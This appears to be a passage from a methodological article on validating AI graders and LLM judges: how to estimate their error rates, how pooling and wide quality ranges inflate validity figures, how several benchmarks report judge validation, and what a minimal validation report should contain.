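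margin of error = 1.96 × √(TNR × (1 − TNR) / number of wrong outputs)

The table applies this to a TNR of 0.7.

| Wrong outputs | Margin of error | Labels needed if 90% are correct | Labels needed if 30% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.20 | 200 | 29 |
| 50 | ±0.13 | 500 | 71 |
| 100 | ±0.09 | 1,000 | 143 |
| 200 | ±0.06 | 2,000 | 286 |
| 400 | ±0.04 | 4,000 | 571 |

If a team labels 200 of a strong model's outputs and only 20 are wrong, it learns only that the TNR is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The other 180 outputs are enough to measure a TPR of 0.9 to within 0.04. Reporting only overall accuracy hides this difference in precision. Even if the judge catches all 20 wrong outputs, the evidence is weak, because a judge that misses one wrong output in seven would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

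Measuring how often a grader catches a strong model's mistakes requires wrong answers from that model, because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. Wrong answers from a weak model take about a seventh as much effort to collect, but pooling the two can overstate the grader's TNR on the strong model. Suppose a team collects 200 wrong answers from Zhou and colleagues' weaker maths model and 20 from the stronger one. The pooled TNR would be about 0.63, with a margin of only ±0.06, but the verifier's TNR on the stronger model is 0.17.

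A team can find a strong model's mistakes with less expert labeling. On problems with verified answers, software can identify the wrong solutions, and the grader can then mark them without seeing the verified answers. Harder questions also produce more mistakes per label, but a grader's true positive rate (TPR) tends to fall on them, so the team should measure the TPR on questions like those it expects in use.

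These margins assume that the labels are independent, and several labels on one question usually aren't. In Zhu's experiment on constructed science answers, the judge accepted 10.4% of the roughly 808 claims that were missing from an answer. The formula gives a margin of about ±2 points, but Zhu's interval, which allows for errors that cluster within questions, is about ±5 points. The 808 verdicts gave only about as much information as 143 independent ones. A team that can collect 1,000 labels will usually learn more by labeling one answer to each of 1,000 questions than ten answers to each of 100.

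### When a wide range makes a poor grader look good

A mix of strong and weak outputs can make a grader look valid when it detects only some crude feature that separates them. Suppose a grader accepts every answer from one model, which is right 90% of the time, and rejects every answer from another, which is right 20% of the time. On an equal mix of their answers, its accuracy is 85%, its kappa is 0.70, its TPR is 0.82 and its TNR is 0.89. But it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either model's output. Reporting results separately for each model would reveal this, because the TNR would be 0 for the stronger model and the TPR would be 0 for the weaker one.

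A real grader might get a similar result from length or formatting. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how much such features reveal in public datasets of paired responses. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters, then tested which response in each pair the predictors would pick. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictors matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench and its successor, 54.7% in RM-Bench and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. (The paper speaks of five datasets, but the fifth rates responses one at a time, so the range of 55–67% rests on four.)

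In RewardBench, choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time because, according to Chen and colleagues, the designers restricted the length of the preferred responses so that graders couldn't succeed by favouring long ones. RM-Bench did better by presenting each pair of responses in three styles, so that style alone rarely identifies the better response.

These results don't show that judges rely on such features. The predictors learned from each dataset's own labels, which a prompted judge has never seen, and in the two cases where Chen and colleagues could test a predictor on another dataset, it did much worse. Surface form can also reflect real quality. For example, a blank answer is both short and bad. The MT-Bench result may mean that people like longer answers. Still, 70% agreement with the MT-Bench votes would be very weak evidence that a judge works well, because a predictor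 that can't follow either response's argument gets 67%.

In another dataset, the labels followed directly from how each response was generated, and the predictors matched 99.6% of them. Teams can create the same problem if they save on expert labelling by counting every strong model's answer as better than a weak model's. A grader could then match nearly all of the labels by recognising the models' styles.

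Small edits offer a stricter test because they leave most of the style unchanged. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to overstate the evidence, for instance by deleting "may" or by extending a result to a larger group. Three people checked which edits changed the claim's meaning. Seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected the verdict, but changed them on only 32% of the edits that should have. When the edit removed a hedge such as "may", they changed their verdicts only 21% of the time.

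Sampling outputs evenly across quality levels is useful for comparing errors, but it also inflates a pooled correlation. Dev and colleagues tested four judges on school essays scored from 1 to 6, including essays generated for each score level. The judges' scores correlated with the intended scores at 0.90 to 0.96. If the essays were spread evenly over the six levels, their scores would have a standard deviation of 1.71. In an ordinary class, where most essays are middling, the standard deviation might be 1, and a correlation of 0.90 would fall to 0.77 by the range-restriction formula. A team that samples evenly should report the judge's errors at each level, or weight the levels by how common they are in use before calculating a correlation.

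### Why a coefficient doesn't carry over to another set

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench contains experts' preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench contains pairs with an objectively correct choice, and RewardBench contains pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table shows kappa for five of the judges.

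| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its full results show Llama dropping 15.) A team that chose Llama for its MT-Bench rank and used it to check correctness would have one of the worst judges in the study.

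Some of the reshuffling is noise. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges have a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51, and neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average, so chance can easily move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, the range is 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's low position is clearly not due to chance. The two benchmarks also measure different abilities, since a judge can predict which answer people will like without being able to check a proof.

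Coefficients are hard to compare even within one benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.51. Most of this gap likely arises because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. The two measures would then describe different sets of outputs. Norman and colleagues attribute gaps like this to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but with that value, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.77.

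Differences in the task have a similar effect. In SummEval, a popular dataset of human ratings for summaries, annotators scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at three papers that used it to test judges. Some had the judge score each summary alone, on scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100, while one also had it choose between two summaries. The papers also defined fluency differently. Their correlations therefore don't measure the same thing, even though they all come from the same human ratings.

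How raters give their labels can also change which judge looks best. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Raters usually have to choose one label even if several seem reasonable, but Guerdan and colleagues argue that they should mark every label they consider reasonable. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first by this standard but seventh when raters had to choose one label. A validation report should therefore describe what the raters had to do and how the team combined their answers.

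### What published validations disclose

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate machine learning research. A judge running on OpenAI's o3-mini checked each agent's code and results against hundreds of pass-or-fail criteria. To validate the judge, the team had people grade partial replications of five papers. Against the human grades, the judge scored 0.83 on both accuracy and F1, which combines precision and the share of true passes it finds. The team concluded that the judge was a reasonable stand-in for a human.

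The team made these replications from scratch or by modifying the original authors' code. The main text doesn't report how many came from AI agents, or how the judge's accuracy varied between replications. The agents it later graded averaged between 2.6% and 21.0% of the available marks. If the judge wrongly accepted 17% of failed criteria, which would be consistent with its accuracy of 0.83, even a submission that failed everything would score about 17%. The lowest-scoring agent averaged 2.6%, so the judge must have wrongly accepted a far smaller share of that agent's failed criteria. One reason is that a submission without the required script automatically gets zero on many criteria. We can therefore learn little from the validation figures about the judge's errors on weak submissions, including how often it denied them marks they had earned.

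Some validations compare how often the grader agrees with people to how often people agree with one another, which is useful but easy to misread. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, three experts who didn't know which model had done the work marked each criterion as passed or failed. The grader agreed with an expert 96.2% of the time (95% interval 94.7% to 97.6%), while the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. The paper describes this as 96.4% of the human level, although the grader disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as the experts disagreed with one another (3.8% versus 0.2%).

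In *GDPval* (2025), also about professional tasks, experts compared whole pieces of work. The automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. This grader looks much worse than the one in MKA because its task was less clear-cut, but it came closer to agreeing with experts as often as they agree with one another.

*SteuerLLM* (2026), a paper on German tax law, reports an overall Kendall correlation of 0.72 between the grader's scores and the average human score, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.82, across 59 evaluations of single statements. It also rightly checks the correlation for each system that wrote the answers, and reports strong correlations for all of them, but with only 59 evaluations in total, these must be much less certain than the overall one.

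*RealityTest* (2026), which studies whether models admit to being AI, discloses more. Two people labelled 305 responses from five text and speech models chosen for their variety, with about 20 responses per model in each of three categories. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a kappa of 0.895 with the human labels, close to the 0.906 between the two people. The paper reports results by category and by model, and how common each category is in the full evaluation.

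The researchers reported results for each model partly to check whether the grader favoured a model from its own developer, Anthropic. They found no sign of this. But with about 61 responses per model and agreement around 93%, the margin of error for each model is about ±6 points, so the check could have missed a moderate bias. Readers need these margins to see how much bias the check rules out.

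### Existing reporting rules

Researchers have proposed several sets of rules for reporting on graders. Zhu's set has four rules. The first is to describe the labelled set wherever a reliability figure appears, including the number of checklist items, answers and questions, the spread of the true scores, and how strongly the items correlate with one another. The second is to report the reliability coefficient calculated on the gold labels beside the same coefficient calculated on the judge's verdicts. If the two are almost identical, as they were in Zhu's experiment, readers can learn little about the judge from the coefficient.

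The third line concerns the dependability coefficient, a statistic from research on exams that measures how far scores lie from the pass mark. It runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to mistake for accuracy, but in Zhu's data it was 0.54 to 0.68 even when the verdicts had no errors. Zhu therefore wants reports to name it clearly and never compare it with an accuracy figure.

The fourth line gives the judge's two error rates, overall and for each checklist item, with intervals that allow for clustering. Zhu considers this the only line that describes the judge directly. A team can also use it to find checklist items that need rewriting. In Zhu's experiment, five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove more than a quarter of the errors.

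Norman and colleagues propose a five-step protocol. Teams should report kappa beside raw agreement, swap the order of the two responses, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks of different kinds. They should also check for position bias whenever a judge's verdicts are highly repeatable. This last step comes from cases like Qwen 3 8B, which gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with a repeatability of 0.99, but chose the response in one position about 69% of the time.

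*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for the reports that AI companies publish about their models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its criteria include whether the company validated an automated grader against people or another grader, how many people took part and how qualified they were, how well they agreed with the grader, and whether the comparison covered all the test items. A company could report all of this, or complete all five of Norman and colleagues' steps, without naming the models whose outputs it labelled. Zhu's lines describe the spread of quality but don't include the models' names either.

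Older fields have rules that fill some of these gaps. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, say that anyone who adjusts a correlation for range restriction or unreliable scores should report it with and without the adjustment, along with the method and every statistic used. A reader who doubts the assumed spread of the target range can then redo the calculation. Much of the dispute over hiring tests was about assumed values like this one.

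In medicine, the STARD checklist (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) addresses spectrum bias. Under it, researchers should report how they recruited patients, how severe the disease was among those who had it, and what other conditions the remaining patients had. They should also give the full table of test results against true diagnoses, include intervals for the error rates, and explain how they handled inconclusive results. For a grader, this means reporting where the outputs came from, how bad the wrong ones were, what the correct ones looked like, and what happened to verdicts that the software couldn't read. Excluding unreadable verdicts can make a grader look much more accurate. Zhu's judge made the right pass-or-fail decision on 93% of the answers with readable verdicts, but on only 80% of all answers if unreadable verdicts count as errors.

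### A minimal report

The following report is for a hypothetical judge that scores answers to chemistry questions from 0 to 10 and passes those that score at least 7. Models A and B are frontier models, and Model C is a small one. The team adjusted the judge's prompt using answers from A and C that were not in the final test, and kept all of B's answers for that test.

| | Model A (July 2026) | Model B (August 2026, held out) | Model C (May 2026) |
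|---|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| Expert score 0–3 | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Expert score 4–6 | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| Expert score 7–8 | 43% | 45% | 33% |
| Expert score 9–10 | 47% | 40% | 12% |
| Share correct | 90% | 85% | 45% |
| TPR (95% interval) | 95% (93–97%) | 94% (92–96%) | 90% (82–95%) |
| TNR (95% interval) | 40% (29–53%) | 43% (34–54%) | 70% (61–78%) |

The rest of the report fits in a second table.

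| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model version, full prompt and test date (September 2026) |
| Sampling | Random answers, one per question, before any filtering |
| Gold labels | Two chemists who did not know which model wrote each answer; a third settled disagreements |
| Unreadable verdicts | None; the team would have counted them as errors |
| Surface-form baseline | Balanced accuracy of 0.56 for a predictor that sees only length and formatting, against 0.68 for the judge, on Models A and B |
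| Added failures | 40 truncated or irrelevant answers, of which the judge passed 6 (15%, interval 7–29%) |
| Uncorrected correlation | 0.48 between the judge's and the experts' scores on Models A and B |
| Corrected correlation | 0.56, using the Case II formula to go from a standard deviation of 1.6 in the sample to 2.0 in the target range; assumes exact expert scores and judge errors of constant size |
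| Source of the 2.0 | Expert scores from an earlier study of similar models, whose answers the team did not keep |
| No claim about | Models weaker than C or stronger than A, models trained against this judge, other subjects and languages |

The report deliberately gives no overall TNR. Pooling the 260 wrong answers would give 54%, which is too high for both frontier models and too low for the small one, and would change if the team labelled more answers from any of them. The judge missed more than half of each frontier model's mistakes, so a similar fourth model would need its own column before anyone relied on its score.
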